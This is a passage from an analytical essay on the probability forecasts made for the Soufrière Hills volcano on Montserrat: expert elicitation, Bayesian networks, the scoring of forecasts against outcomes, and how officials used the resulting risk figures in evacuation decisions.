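| In 5 to 30 years | 15% | 20% |
| After 30 years or more | 9% | 13% |

The standard deviations were 9 to 17 percentage points, so the order of the first two rows means little. The experts had given a combined 67% chance of an eruption in the first five years, but none occurred. If nothing else had changed, ruling out the first two rows would have left a 61% chance of an eruption in the following 25 years and a 39% chance of a longer wait.

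In Aspinall's demonstration, the monitoring data multiplied the odds of a restart by almost six. In October, the data lowered the odds of an eruption within a year, multiplying them by about 0.8. The experts were unsure what the observations meant, and their combined probability that the system was becoming more likely to erupt stayed close to 50%. They would have expected clearer signs if an eruption were coming within a year, so the ambiguous evidence counted slightly against one.

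Averaging also kept the effect small. Suppose gas, earthquakes and ground movement each indicate a 70% chance that the system is becoming more likely to erupt. Their average is still 70%, but if they were independent evidence and the starting odds were even, combining them by Bayes' rule would give 93%.

The more cautious method is partly justified here because each expert's judgements about the three signals were not independent. Experts who saw the gas as a sign of danger tended to see the earthquakes and ground movement that way too. Multiplying the three judgements as if they were independent could have counted one general impression three times.

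### Where the experts disagreed

Three of the experts thought the ground movement showed that the system was becoming more likely to erupt, while most of the others were unsure. During the discussion they had generally agreed that inflation meant a rising potential to erupt. But some thought the inflation was flattening out and others thought it was still increasing, so they disagreed about the data as well as the theory.

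The experts had more trouble with the idea of an episodic regime. Sheldrake and colleagues asked them how likely the observed gas output would be in each regime. For the episodic regime, almost everyone gave a wide range centred on 50%, which suggests they had no clear idea what to expect. For the persistent regime, the medians ranged from 25% to 80%.

Asking the question in both directions tested whether each expert's answers were consistent. One expert gave the observed gas output an 80% chance in a persistent regime and 20% in an episodic one. With even starting odds, those figures imply an 80% chance that the regime was persistent, which was also the expert's direct answer. Another expert gave 50% for both regimes, so the gas should have made no difference, but put the chance of a persistent regime at 85% when asked directly. That expert may have had other reasons to think the regime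 was persistent, so the answers don't necessarily conflict. Sheldrake and colleagues note that the same expert attached unusual importance to the earthquakes.

Some answers about the eruptive trend were so incoherent that the organisers asked the questions again after the meeting. They had originally asked only about a persistent regime and inferred the rest, but this time they asked about both regimes. The answers became more coherent for a diminishing trend but stayed ambiguous for an escalating or steady one.

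### Two routes to about one in three

At the October meeting, the experts also directly estimated the chance that the next 12 months would bring no collapse, no new dome growth and no magmatic explosion. Their weighted median was 67%, which leaves a 33% chance of at least one of these events. The network's figure for an eruption was 32%.

The SAC's direct estimate of the probability of renewed lava extrusion was also about one in three (34.1%, with a range of 6.3 to 66.1%). Aspinall presented this estimate in July 2013, so the committee must have made it before the October elicitation, but he did not give its date.

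This agreement suggests that the network represented the experts' beliefs reasonably well. As with the hazard maps, it does not validate the figures, because the same small community produced them from much the same data. One question could supply the answer without a network, but Sheldrake and colleagues argue that a network also shows which parts of the reasoning cause the most uncertainty and how the forecast should change with new evidence. Here the greatest uncertainty came from the volcano's long-run behaviour and the meaning of the continuing gas emissions. The team thought that several more years of similar data would probably not justify declaring the eruption over.

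They also defend the network as a way to reason about causes rather than correlations. Most eruption forecasts rely on how often unrest has preceded eruptions. Soufrière Hills had only about 20 years of monitoring data, and some of the processes the scientists wanted to understand last at least that long. Scientists also can't open a magma chamber to confirm what caused an eruption, as doctors can sometimes confirm a cause of death by post-mortem.

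The argument is sound, but Sheldrake and colleagues only partly applied it in this network. They avoided naming particular processes because theories of magma systems were changing. Instead, they defined the hidden state for the monitoring data as anything that made an eruption more likely. This let experts with different theories answer the same question, but the hidden state explains little because it is defined by its effect. Sheldrake and colleagues acknowledge that the broad definition probably increased the uncertainty, since the experts may have had different processes in mind.

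### Networks in a crisis: Santorini and Guadeloupe

When Santorini became restless in 2011–2012, the British government needed to plan for its nationals on the island. Aspinall and Woo quickly built a network to help, which they describe in *Santorini unrest 2011–2012* (2014). A version from 20 March 2012 gave a 37% chance that nothing would happen that year, 32% that magma would rise but fail to erupt, 30% that an eruption would begin with lava, and 0.4% that it would begin with an explosion. The unrest ended without an eruption. The low chance of an explosive start may have been more useful to emergency planners than the total chance of an eruption, because slow-moving lava leaves more time to evacuate people.

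*Retrospective analysis of uncertain eruption precursors at La Soufrière volcano, Guadeloupe, 1975–77* (Hincks, Komorowski and colleagues, 2014) applied the method to the disputed evacuation of 1976. The network's 16 nodes represented five hidden processes, ten kinds of observation and the outcome over the next three months. Seven volcanologists answered 62 questions in November 2007. Hincks and colleagues weighted the volcanologists' answers equally because the group was small and its members had different specialisms.

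Until early July 1976, the network's estimated chance of a magmatic eruption (one that expels fresh magma) was less than 1%, even at the upper end of its range. From 9 July the median rose to about 30%. On 31 August the mean was about 40%, compared with 50% for no eruption. Hincks and colleagues conclude that the evacuation was defensible and that the evidence did not justify the confidence some scientists on either side had shown.

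The estimate for August included a false signal. Some scientists had reported fresh volcanic glass in the ash, which would have meant that new magma was reaching the surface. The material was probably either glass from an eruption in about 1530 or misidentified clay. The network allowed for such mistakes by including the probability of a false report. It also showed that shallow earthquakes were the most informative observations for the experts, while the tilt and sulphur dioxide measurements of the time contributed little.

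The network did badly on steam explosions, which need no fresh magma at the surface. It gave them only about a 10% chance from 9 July, although one had occurred the day before and 16 more occurred by 10 November. It did not link one explosion to the next, a flaw Hincks and colleagues acknowledge. Hindsight may also have affected the other estimates, because the experts knew that no magmatic eruption had followed and admitted that they could not fully return to the thinking of 1976.

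### Why the ground is still rising

*Explaining the continuing inflation of Montserrat* (Neuberg and Taisne, 2021) describes how the island's ground sinks when lava emerges and rises during pauses. The simplest explanation is that magma collects in an underground chamber until it erupts. On this view, the ground has been rising since 2010 because the chamber is filling again.

The alternative is that magma stopped arriving years ago and the crust is still adjusting. Hot rock around a magma chamber deforms slowly under pressure, a little like putty, so the surface can keep rising after the supply of magma has stopped. Neuberg and Pascal proposed this explanation in *The continuing inflation of Montserrat* (2020). The SAC had already raised it in November 2019 as a possible cause of part of the movement, according to ZJB Radio's *Soufriere Hills Volcano Shows No Significant Change, says SAC*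 (2019).

Hickey, Pascal and colleagues (2021), in *Magma system pressurisation and long-term surface deformation at Soufrière Hills Volcano, Montserrat*, found that the slow response of the crust could not explain the long-term movement alone, so pressure in the magma system must also have been rising. But the extra pressure could come from new magma, from gas, or from magma overturning within the system. The title of their later paper is its conclusion, *Magma pressurisation sustains ongoing eruptive episode at dome-building Soufrière Hills Volcano*. Karen Pascal of the observatory worked on both sides of this question.

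In Aspinall's network, if inflation and gas were not evidence of a continuing magma supply, the chance of a restart would stay at 22.8% instead of rising to 42.1%. Adding low-frequency earthquakes would raise it to about 48% instead of 63%. If only inflation were discounted, the chance would probably lie between the two figures in each case, because gas would still count as evidence.

The SAC's own explanation has shifted. In November 2022, when Neuberg was its outgoing chair, the committee called a continued supply of magma and gas "the best explanation", according to Discover Montserrat's *Increased Volcanic Activity Unlikely in the Coming Year, Says Scientific Advisory Committee*. A year later it cited rising pressure at depth, "possibly driven by" a continued supply, according to Discover Montserrat's *Increased “Unrest” at Soufrière Hills Volcano, Says SAC Report* (2023). The inflation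 has slowed since then, but either a relaxing crust or a dwindling supply of magma would produce such a slowdown.

Low-frequency earthquake activity, however, began rising in June 2024 and reached levels not seen since 2012, according to Safety Steps' *Preliminary Statement Scientific Advisory Committee (SAC) 29* (2024). Discover Montserrat reports that the higher rates continued through 2025. In Aspinall's network, this would have considerably raised the chance of a restart, but the committee considered several explanations and concluded that none seemed to signal an impending restart.

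### Eruptions without warning

In the full report on its November 2024 meeting, the SAC also estimated the risk from an "out-of-the-blue" eruption. Discover Montserrat's *Scientific Report Confirms Montserrat’s Volcano Remains in a State of Unrest* quotes an annual risk of death below 3 in a million for someone working in Zone V, the closed area around the volcano, at current levels of access. The committee compared this with the risk from hurricanes or regional earthquakes. Discover Montserrat's account gives no probability that lava extrusion will restart, but that matters less to these workers than the chance that it restarts before they can leave.

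The Guadeloupe network shows how difficult that chance is to estimate. When Hincks and colleagues entered observations showing no unusual activity of any kind, the median probability of a magmatic eruption within three months was about 1 in 100 billion. That is about one eruption every 25 billion years, which is longer than the age of the universe. They warn that the number is not definitive.

A calculation can produce such tiny figures when it treats each missing signal as unrelated to the others. If each of ten signals had a 10% chance of failing to appear before an eruption, and the failures were independent, all ten would fail only once in 10 billion eruptions. But if magma can sometimes rise through an open path without breaking much rock, several signals may be missing for the same reason. Hincks and colleagues point to the Soufrière volcano on St Vincent, which erupted in 1971 and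 1979 with almost no recorded earthquakes beforehand. In 1971 the nearest seismometer was 30 km away. In 1979 instruments on the volcano itself detected only weak tremor, and only in the 12 hours before the first explosion.

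## How the forecasts compared with what happened

If a volcanologist gives an explosion a 10% chance and it happens, the forecast may still have been good. Judging such forecasts therefore requires a long series of them. By 2013 the SAC's scientists had checked 110 of their scenario forecasts against what the volcano did. Most passed, though the test may have been easy.

### The scorecard

The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

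BS = [(f₁ − o₁)² + (f₂ − o₂)² + … + (fₙ − oₙ)²] / n

Here f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect set of forecasts scores 0. The Brier skill score compares this result with the score of a reference forecast for the same events:

BSS = (BS_ref − BS) / BS_ref

Meteorologists often use an event's long-run frequency, ō, as the reference. Someone who always forecasts ō gets an average Brier score of ō(1 − ō), and this is the reference in the formulas that Aspinall presented with the results in July 2013. The last row here follows by subtraction:

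| | Forecasts | Positive skill score | Zero or negative | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 110 | 84 | 26 | 76% |
| Life-critical | 75 | 61 | 14 | 81% |
| Others | 35 | 23 | 12 | 66% |

Aspinall gives the life-critical rate as 83%, and so do Aspinall and Wadge, but 61 out of 75 is 81%. The counts may be off by one, since 62 successes and 13 failures would give 83%, but so small an error would hardly matter.

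The choice of reference matters a great deal. Aspinall and Wadge call theirs an "uninformed" baseline but do not give its value. A long-run frequency is hard to come by on Montserrat, because nobody has a long record of how often a growing dome collapses into, say, the Belham valley. An uninformed forecaster might simply answer 50% every time. Single forecasts would score very differently against that reference and against one of 10%:

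| Forecast | Outcome | Skill against 50% | Skill against 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No event | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| 10% | No event | 0.96 | 0 |
| 30% | No event | 0.64 | −8 |
| 30% | Event | −0.96 | 0.40 |
| 10% | Event | −2.24 | 0 |

When the baseline is a 50% forecast, any forecast on the correct side of 50% gets a positive score, which takes no skill if the events are rare. Suppose a committee gives each of ten scenarios a 10% chance and one of them happens. Nine of the ten forecasts get a positive score, for a success rate of 90%. But the average Brier score is 0.09, which equals ō(1 − ō) for an observed frequency ō of 10%, so the committee has shown no skill beyond knowing how common such events are. A committee that gave every scenario a one-in-a-million chance would also have a success rate of 90%.

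The wording of the questions may have made success easier still. Aspinall's example of a typical question is how probable it is that the "first significant development" within a year will be the return of lava. Only one development can come first, so at least four of any five candidates will not. Someone who knew nothing about volcanoes and gave each of the five a 20% probability would therefore succeed at least 80% of the time, which is about the SAC's rate.

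The committee may still have been skilled. If the reference was low, its 81% success rate would be impressive, because a 30% forecast of something that never happened would count as a bad failure. But we can't judge the 81% without knowing the reference. The success rate was higher for life-critical events, which a 50% reference would produce if those events were rarer than the others.

The 110 forecasts are also not independent, because the committee usually met every six months and typically looked 12 months ahead. One quiet year could therefore make forecasts from two or three meetings correct. A more informative check would group the forecasts by probability and see whether about one in ten of the events given a 10% probability happened.

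Aspinall notes that the 14 life-critical forecasts that showed no skill include some important life-threatening scenarios, and concludes that the scientists had been cautious. Presumably they gave a dangerous event a high probability and it did not happen, which is a better mistake than the opposite one. But this explanation covers only "some" of the 14. Against a 50% reference, a forecast shows no skill if the scientists gave an event at least an even chance and it did not happen, or if they gave it no more than an even chance and it did. The second kind of failure is not cautious, and Aspinall's scorecard does not separate the two.

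The casualty estimates are even harder to check. In December 1997 the scientists gave a 9–13% chance that the volcano would kill at least one resident within six months if people stayed where they were. Nobody died, which is consistent with the estimate, but no deaths would also have been the most likely result if the true chance had been 1% or 30%. The scientists would have needed to observe several hundred similar six-month periods to test their estimate of a 0.3–1.0% chance of 50 or more deaths.

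### The explosion of September 1996

Early in the eruption, the scientists put the probability of a significant explosion at 10%, according to the Montserrat Volcano Observatory's *Overview of the Eruption at Soufriere Hills Volcano, Montserrat* (1997). The observatory did not say whether this covered a month, the whole eruption or some other period, so the forecast cannot be scored.

*Report Of The Explosive Event Of September 17-18, 1996*, by McGuire, Norton and colleagues, describes the explosion of 17 September 1996. The dome was larger than ever, at 27 to 28 million cubic metres, and parts of it had collapsed every 10 to 14 days since late July. Pyroclastic flows began at 11:30 and ran down the Tar River valley almost without a break for nine hours, stripping rock from the dome's eastern side. After three quieter hours, an explosive phase began at 23:42 and lasted about 48 minutes. Falling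 blocks damaged more than half the buildings in Long Ground, a village north-east of the dome, and set several on fire. Most of the scientists who were not already at the observatory learned of the eruption from the rumble, thunder and howling dogs.

They had seen possible warning signs, but the signs conflicted. A survey point beside the dome had been moving outwards by about 1 cm a day, but the daily number of volcano-tectonic earthquakes, which occur when rock breaks, had fallen from 211 on 11 September to 33 on the 17th. None of the earlier flows had led to an explosion. The Montserrat Volcano Observatory's *Scientific Report 35* (1996) notes that the volcano had not behaved this way before. Six months later the observatory acknowledged that its staff had not recognised the build-up while it was happening.

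The scientists had listed an explosion as a possibility but could not predict this one on the day. McGuire and colleagues write that, because of this experience, a similar afternoon of sustained flows would now trigger an evacuation of the area south of the Belham valley before an explosion became likely.

McGuire and colleagues also drew a weaker lesson from the swarms of earthquakes, which had come about every 11.5 hours, close to the rhythm of the tides. They suggested that a large, unstable dome and high tidal stress together gave the best conditions for another explosion. But a single explosion is little evidence for a rule, and this one had come five days after the most recent tidal peak.

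### How long the eruption would last

In March 1997 the Montserrat Volcano Observatory asked 15 scientists, ten of them its own staff and five in the UK, how much longer the eruption would continue. The mean answer was 2.4 years, and the range extended to about 50 years. The observatory warned against taking the mean literally, since there was "no rational basis for predicting the length of the eruption". It also called the elicitation method experimental and acknowledged early problems with the questions about explosions.

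The mean estimate of 2.4 years ran to about August 1999. At that point it looked slightly too long, because lava had stopped in March 1998. But lava returned in November 1999 and, according to the dates Wadge and colleagues give for the later phases, last erupted in February 2010. That was almost 13 years after the elicitation, more than five times the mean estimate.

The true value lay inside the range, so the forecast was correct by the standards of the classical model. The scientists deserve some credit for recognising how uncertain they were, but a range that extends to 50 years is almost useless to a planner. The two published numbers are also hard to reconcile. If 50 years was the usual 95% quantile, the 5% chance of a longer eruption would alone have added at least 2.5 years to the mean. The 2.4 was therefore probably an average of the scientists' central estimates, or else 50 years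 was a more extreme value than the 95% quantile.

The later statistical forecast is also difficult to judge, because the result depends on what counts as the end of the eruption. In 2003 Sparks and Aspinall calculated a 3% chance that the eruption would stop within six months and a 50% chance that it would last 20 years or more in total. Lava stopped erupting that July and did not return until August 2005. They were right if that two-year break counts as a pause, but if it counts as an end, something they had considered very unlikely happened. Whether the eruption reached 20 years also depends on the definition. It lasted less than 15 years if counted to the last lava, but by the SAC's criteria it has now gone on for more than 30. The forecasters would have needed to define "stop" beforehand, and a resident waiting to go home might have chosen a different definition.

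The observatory's overview of 29 March 1997 also listed the Tar River valley as the most probable route for flows over the next few months, and described increasing danger around the White River, to the south. The first significant flows entered the White River valley the next day. But the overview did not single out the northern valleys, where 19 people died less than three months later.

### The Galways Wall

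Flows could enter the White River valley because the Galways Wall, the part of the crater rim that had held back the dome on its south side, had worn away. The loss of the wall is the best example of a forecast that came true. In *Deformation of the Galway's Wall and Related Volcanic Activity*, Young, Barclay and colleagues report that the wall began to shed landslides in October 1996. About 100,000 cubic metres fell on 26 November. By 1 December two large cracks had appeared on the mountain beside the wall, and one widened by 33 cm in five days.

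The scientists thought that magma was pushing in behind the wall and that the wall would most likely crumble gradually. In the worst case, the wall would fail all at once and release a sideways blast to the south, which might develop into a sustained eruption that threatened Plymouth. Because of that possibility, they recommended on 3 December that the authorities completely close zones A to D on the risk map.

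The swarm of earthquakes stopped about a week later, and lava broke through at the surface. The wall then crumbled over the following months, which the scientists had thought the most likely outcome. In the March 1997 elicitation they gave a sudden failure a much lower probability than they had in November, although they still disagreed widely about it. Young and colleagues write that the wall eroded in "slow and predictable stages". "Predictable" overstates it, since the scientists had feared a climax in early December, but they had ranked the outcomes correctly and acted on the worst one as well as the most likely. Young and colleagues also warned that the northern and western crater walls could crumble too, with much worse consequences for people.

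### The collapse of 26 December 1997

The worst case, or something close to it, happened a year later. By the autumn of 1997 flows were running down the Galways side of the volcano again, and the Ministry of Defence's *Montserrat Situation report* (1997) for 4 November described a major event as imminent. Seven weeks later, earthquakes shook the volcano throughout Christmas Day, and early the next morning a debris avalanche ran down the White River valley. According to the Montserrat Volcano Observatory's *Scientific Report 81* (1998), this set off a series of very large pyroclastic flows and an energetic surge that "may have been associated with a lateral blast".

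The scientists had finished their first full risk assessment only two weeks before. They knew that the dome was growing towards the south-west and that flows were entering the White River valley, and they noted that this reduced the danger to the Belham valley for the time being. But the Montserrat Volcano Observatory's published list included only scenarios likely to cause five or more casualties, so it had no figure for a blast over evacuated land, which included the south-west. The most likely blast on the list, to the north-west, had odds of 1 in 4,000.

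That was a sensible way to choose scenarios for protecting people, and because of the evacuation the blast killed nobody. But it left a gap in the record of forecasts, because the most violent event of the eruption had no published probability. A reader could also have taken the low probability of a blast to the north-west to mean that the volcano was unlikely to produce a blast at all, when the figure was low partly because it covered only one direction. The blast to the south-west does not refute that figure, but it was a good reason to reassess how easily a collapse could turn into a blast.

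### Did anything surprise the scientists?

Aspinall and Wadge go further than the scorecard, writing that no hazard had yet surprised the scientists or exceeded their scenarios in size or intensity. Their claim is about the formal assessments that began in December 1997, so it is not contradicted by the explosion of September 1996 or the surge that travelled unexpectedly far down the Belham valley in June 1997.

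The claim about size is believable but easy to satisfy, because the scientists had considered an explosion 100 times as intense as the one in September 1996. The volcano was unlikely to exceed a limit that high, and it never came close.

On 20 March 2000, about 28 million cubic metres of rock collapsed into the Tar River valley, the second-largest collapse up to then. It removed about 95% of a dome that had taken four months to grow. Watts, Thompson and colleagues, in *The 20 March, 2000, Collapse of the November 1999 Dome*, conclude that heavy rain probably triggered the collapse. The rain had started only shortly before. Scientists had known since 1998 that rain could do this, so this kind of event was familiar, but they could not have forecast its date.

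On another occasion the volcano exploded and sent a flow down from the west side of the dome. Erik Klemetti, in *Discover* magazine, quotes the observatory's report from that morning: "The explosion happened without any warning. There was no precursory seismic activity." The explosion clearly surprised the people watching the instruments, so Aspinall and Wadge's claim holds only if a surprise means an event that nobody had imagined. People working near the volcano need time to leave, so for them the danger is an event that comes without warning, even if someone had imagined it.

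In 2002 and 2003, the scientists feared a large collapse to the north-west, which would threaten the Belham valley. On 12 July 2003 a huge collapse went east instead and removed the danger. The panel had listed this possibility, along with a collapse towards the valley and an end to the eruption. A list that broad was likely to include whatever happened, so the quality of the forecast depends on the probabilities it gave, which a single outcome can hardly test.

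### A mistake that all the experts shared

Over the years, the scientists had many chances to compare their forecasts with what the volcano did and see where they had been wrong. The specialists in the XMRV elicitation had no such record to learn from when they estimated how many people carried a virus that researchers later attributed to laboratory contamination.

Besides the figure of one in 279 for the United States, Aspinall reports weighted estimates of one in 334 for Canada and one in 450 for both Britain and France. The range for each country was one in 12 to one in 305,500. The estimate for the world's adults was one carrier in 126, with a range from one in 1.2 to one in 452,300.

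The two ends of each country's range differ by a factor of about 25,000, yet even the lowest value implied about three infected people in every million. The question was phrased as "one in how many?", which left no way to answer zero. The other questions had the same flaw. The group estimated that 92.7% of carriers had no symptoms, with a range of 64 to 99%, but that percentage is meaningless if there are no carriers.

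The specialists noticed that published infection rates varied from study to study. They thought laboratories might have treated their samples differently or used tests that were not equally sensitive. Contamination would also have explained the variation, and by June 2011 people were arguing heatedly in public about that possibility. Anglia ME Action, a patients' group that Aspinall quotes, objected that contamination could not explain why more than one laboratory had found the virus more often in patients than in healthy people. Contamination could have caused that pattern if the laboratories had handled the two sets of samples differently.

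Aspinall lists the case among the method's unsolved problems and says that the facilitator had not fully understood the context. But a facilitator can hardly be expected to know more about a virus than the specialists do, and changing the questions might have helped more. The organisers could have first asked, as in an event tree, how likely it was that the virus infected people at all. If the group had put even a 10% chance on "not at all", the lower end of every 90% range would have been zero, and readers would have seen that the problem might not exist.

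In December 1997 most of the Montserrat scientists believed that their instruments would probably detect the approach of an eruption much larger than any so far. No such eruption has come, so nobody knows whether they were right.

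## What the authorities did with the probabilities

By the time the scientists finished their first full risk assessment in December 1997, the authorities had already evacuated most of the south. The probabilities mattered mainly for people farther north, where officials still had to decide who could stay. Even there, few decisions can be traced to a particular probability, because the authorities gave the scientists no formal account of why they moved a boundary.

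### From a report to a line on the map

The SAC publishes its findings within a few weeks of each meeting, as a summary of four or five pages and a full report with the technical analysis. According to Aspinall and Wadge, the committee generally states whether the risk in the populated areas has risen, fallen or stayed the same. It also gives F-N curves, individual risks for each zone and the added risk to people who work near the volcano. The scientists plot the individual risks on a logarithmic ladder beside the risks from everyday hazards and occupations.

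The authorities restrict or reopen zones mainly in response to the hazard level that the observatory recommends. The committee calculates individual risk for those zones, so a new boundary changes its figures. If officials add a dangerous strip of land to a zone, the average risk there goes up even though the volcano has not changed.

### Warnings about the airport

Until the summer of 1997, officials mostly received maps and warnings rather than probabilities of death. The observatory divided the danger area into small zones and redrew them as the volcano changed. Clay and colleagues explain that this "micro-zonation" was necessary because the north did not yet have the facilities for everyone to live there, but that it required risk assessments "at the limits of what is scientifically and practically possible".

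The scientists' warning about the airport was clear even without a probability. On 9 June 1997, 16 days before the fatal collapse, Aspinall sent the island's government a statement on behalf of the observatory's team. The politician Donaldson Romeo later quoted it in a letter to Tony Blair, which he published in *Premier Donaldson Romeo Releases 2005 Letter to Former UK Prime Minister* (Romeo, 2018). The scientists warned that the airport might get only 90 seconds' notice of a flow, and that they could not guarantee even that. They also proposed that the authorities respond immediately in the areas below a certain northern ravine if two or more flows travelled about 2 km down it within a few hours.

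The authorities kept the airport open, and the observatory stationed staff there to give warning. Clay and colleagues attribute the airport's escape on 25 June to a late, minor change at the volcano's summit, which sent the flow along a less direct route. They agree with the scientists that contingency planners should have given scientists a larger and more formal role. Senior officials in London had no direct scientific support and relied largely on information forwarded from Montserrat. In a Commons debate, a speaker complained that nobody in the system had both responsibility for governing Montserrat and the money to do anything there (Hansard, 1998).

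With a probability, officials might have had to decide how much danger to accept at the airport, but they would still have needed another way to supply the island. In September 1995, the Governor and British military planners had identified the need for an emergency jetty in the north. Approval to build it took about a year, and a British minister handed over the jetty only a week before the collapse.

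### Why people were in the exclusion zone

Romeo's letter also quotes the inquest into the deaths. The jury found that many evacuees had seen overcrowding, poor sanitation and a lack of privacy in the public shelters, and had preferred to risk staying at home in the closed area. The jury called the efforts to improve the shelters "too little, too late". The coroner, Rhys Burriss, described the British response to the housing shortage as "unimaginative, grudging and tardy".

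Romeo was pleading for evacuees who faced removal from the United States, and so had reason to choose the harshest passages. But other accounts support the jury. Residents interviewed in 2003 for *Whose reality counts?* (Haynes, Barclay and Pidgeon, 2008) gave much the same explanation. The Irish Times' *A mountain of misery* describes a mother of four in a shelter who received vouchers worth £60 a month, and whose children's father regularly went back to tend crops at the foot of the volcano. Other people had never left. The residents of Cork Hill were still at home on 25 June, when the flow passed within yards of a school full of children. The newspaper blamed fear of the shelters and inconsistent advice from the government and the volcanologists.

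A more precise probability would have done little to change most of these reasons. A farmer who believed each visit was dangerous might still have gone if the family needed the crops. Better shelters and more generous support would probably have kept more people out of the zone.

### Decisions that followed the assessments

After June 1997, several important decisions came soon after a scientific assessment. Clay and colleagues' account gives this sequence:

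| Assessment | What the scientists found | What the authorities did |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August 1997 | It was risky for people to stay in Salem | The Governor ordered the evacuation of Salem and two nearby settlements the next day |
| December 1997 | The north was safe enough to live in | Britain continued to support people living there |
| July 1998 | Activity and risk had fallen | People began to reoccupy Salem on 1 October |
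| March 1999 | Risk in populated areas had fallen to the level of other Caribbean islands with dormant volcanoes | Britain began to pay for evacuees to return in May |

The August decision to evacuate Salem is the one that most closely matches an elicitation. But the volcano had also become much more active that summer, so the Governor might have made the same decision without the elicitation.

The probabilities in the December assessment, by contrast, gave ministers a reason to let people stay on the island, when they might otherwise have felt pressure to evacuate it. According to the Montserrat Volcano Observatory, the scientists in Antigua could not identify any earlier eruption during which anyone had made a detailed risk assessment. The UK's Chief Scientific Adviser validated this one, and the government published the full findings.

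The authorities did not always follow scientific advice. In late 1997 the Chief Scientific Adviser and the Chief Medical Officer strongly recommended that everyone leave the Central Zone, a buffer between the closed south and the north, because of the health risk from ash. The authorities told residents about the danger and let them decide whether to leave. Clay and colleagues link this decision to delays in providing housing in the north.

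In March 1999 the development secretary, Clare Short, told Parliament that the risk of a major eruption was now similar to that on other volcanic islands in the Caribbean (Hansard, 1999). Her answer contained no probability, although the full report went to the parliamentary libraries. A listener could easily have taken the comparison for an all-clear. Lava returned eight months later, though this does not prove the assessment wrong.

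### Why nobody has died since

The volcano has killed nobody since June 1997, which Aspinall and Wadge credit to "risk-informed" measures. In the same chapter, they acknowledge that "few if any" boundary decisions can be tied directly to specific SAC advice, although most were consistent with the risks the scientists had assessed. This makes the evidence that the committee's probabilities prevented deaths much weaker.

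They also point out that several later flows travelled far enough towards populated areas that they could easily have hurt people if the authorities had not updated the access restrictions in response to advice from the risk assessments. This is plausible, but without a record of the officials' reasoning, nobody can separate the effect of the committee's figures from that of the observatory's hazard levels.

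The December 1997 estimates suggest that the risk of deaths depended heavily on where people lived. With people living where they were then, the scientists estimated a 9–13% chance of at least one death in six months. If that risk had stayed constant for the 12 years until lava last emerged, the chance of no deaths over the whole period would have been about 4–10%. Strict exclusion, which would have moved 134 people, would have raised that chance to about 90%. This comparison is rough because the real risk rose and fell. But moving those people would have protected them even if no one had calculated the benefit.

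Before the first full assessment, the authorities had also evacuated the area that the blast of 26 December 1997 would hit. Clay and colleagues credit timely evacuation, emigration, good order in the shelters, the infrastructure in the north and dedicated health workers with protecting life and health, but they conclude that some successes came "more by luck than judgement".

Officials used monitoring to help decide when to act, and the probabilities to help judge which relocations would make people much safer and which would uproot them for little benefit. The probabilities also gave officials grounds for leaving people where they were.

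### No tolerable level of risk

The authorities could use the probabilities to rank their options, but to choose one, somebody had to decide how much risk was too much. Aspinall and Wadge report that nobody had established a tolerable level of volcanic risk, on Montserrat or elsewhere, and that the island's authorities had not used cost-benefit analysis or a probability threshold to decide on evacuations.

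The individual risks from December 1997 show how much such a limit would have mattered:

| Highest tolerable risk of death in a year | Inhabited areas to clear | People to move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 134 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3 and 4 | 753 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | All | About 4,100 |

These limits are hypothetical. Each is compatible with the same scientific findings, but the first would have required about 3% of the population to move and the last would have required everyone to leave the island.

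A limit on societal risk could have led to a different decision. Suppose the authorities had accepted no more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of ten or more deaths in six months. Clearing area 4 would have left a chance of about 1 in 300 to 1 in 400, so they would have had to clear area 3 as well, which would have just met the limit. Under an individual risk limit of 1 in 1,000, people in area 3 could have stayed.

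A fixed limit would have had its own problems. The estimate for area 3 was 1 in 5,000, only twice the second limit in the table, and the scientists' figures could easily have been wrong by more than a factor of two. A modest change in their judgement could have forced more than 600 people to leave their homes or allowed them to return. Officials would also have needed a rule for handling uncertain estimates.

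Those who benefited from taking a risk were also not always those who would pay if it went wrong, which Clay and colleagues describe as a possible moral hazard. Until mid-1997, the island's government preferred riskier options that would do less damage to the economy, while Britain would bear much of the cost if they failed. After that, the island's government became more cautious and argued, for example, that new British-funded buildings should withstand winds of about 150 miles per hour instead of the regional standard of 125.

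The Governor faced conflicting demands from the two governments. Haynes and colleagues found that London insisted on strict adherence to safety rules, while local ministers wanted fewer restrictions. Many local officials and residents, and some of the scientists, thought the British were too cautious. Nobody had properly consulted the public on how much risk to tolerate.

According to Discover Montserrat, Premier Reuben Meade was asked in July 2025 what the government had learned from the 1997 deaths. He listed public education, timely communication, shelters in the north, control of access and community involvement in planning, but did not mention a tolerable level of risk.

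### What people understood and whom they trusted

Haynes and colleagues interviewed 35 residents and 31 scientists and officials, mostly in early 2003, and collected questionnaires from 173 residents in 2004. They tried to represent the island's population but did not sample randomly. Many of the interviews took place during an unpopular evacuation, which may have made the answers more critical.

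Residents knew a lot about the volcano. For example, 94% knew that pyroclastic flows were hotter than boiling water and that nobody could outrun them. But fewer than half knew that the volcano could be dangerous when the dome was not growing. People who knew more were not consistently more likely to agree with the official advice.

Probability terms such as "high", "1 in 100" and "between 1 and 30%" confused many residents. The scientists had actually said "*more than* 1 in 100", which could mean a much greater danger. Evacuations that were not followed by an eruption also damaged trust. About a third of respondents thought the scientists had made a mistake in such cases, and a similar share thought people should be able to return after a few quiet weeks.

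On a five-point scale, residents gave friends and family an average trust score of 4.24 and the scientists 3.94. Fewer than half trusted either government. Yet 65% agreed that the scientists exaggerated the chance of volcanic activity. Someone could respect the scientists' competence and still find them too cautious. More than half of respondents were unclear about who was responsible for what, and one resident described a leading scientist as "just like the Governor".

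Residents also weighed benefits against risks. When asked about an evacuated area with limited daytime entry, 71% would tolerate someone going in once to collect property, 31% would tolerate daily trips to look after animals and crops, and 15% would tolerate living there full time. Expatriates and wealthier residents tended to complain most about the restrictions, but the people who quietly broke them were mostly poorer Montserratians. Officials who listened only to complaints would therefore have missed the people in the most danger.

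Scientists and officials blamed each other for some of the confusion. The scientists thought that officials understood little about the volcano and had read too much precision into their advice when drawing the 2002 boundary. Ministers considered their own knowledge adequate. Officials felt that the scientists had not explained the uncertainties well and were distancing themselves from emergency management to avoid legal liability. The scientists replied that their job was to advise, and that people expected them to predict the volcano more accurately than anyone could. The scientists thought public meetings and radio phone-ins worked best, but these had become rare by then.

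Many local officials also objected to the British medical risk scale and to British judgements of acceptable risk. These objections are consistent with the popularity of the risk ladder, because an official can find it useful to compare the volcano with road accidents without agreeing that the two risks are equally acceptable.

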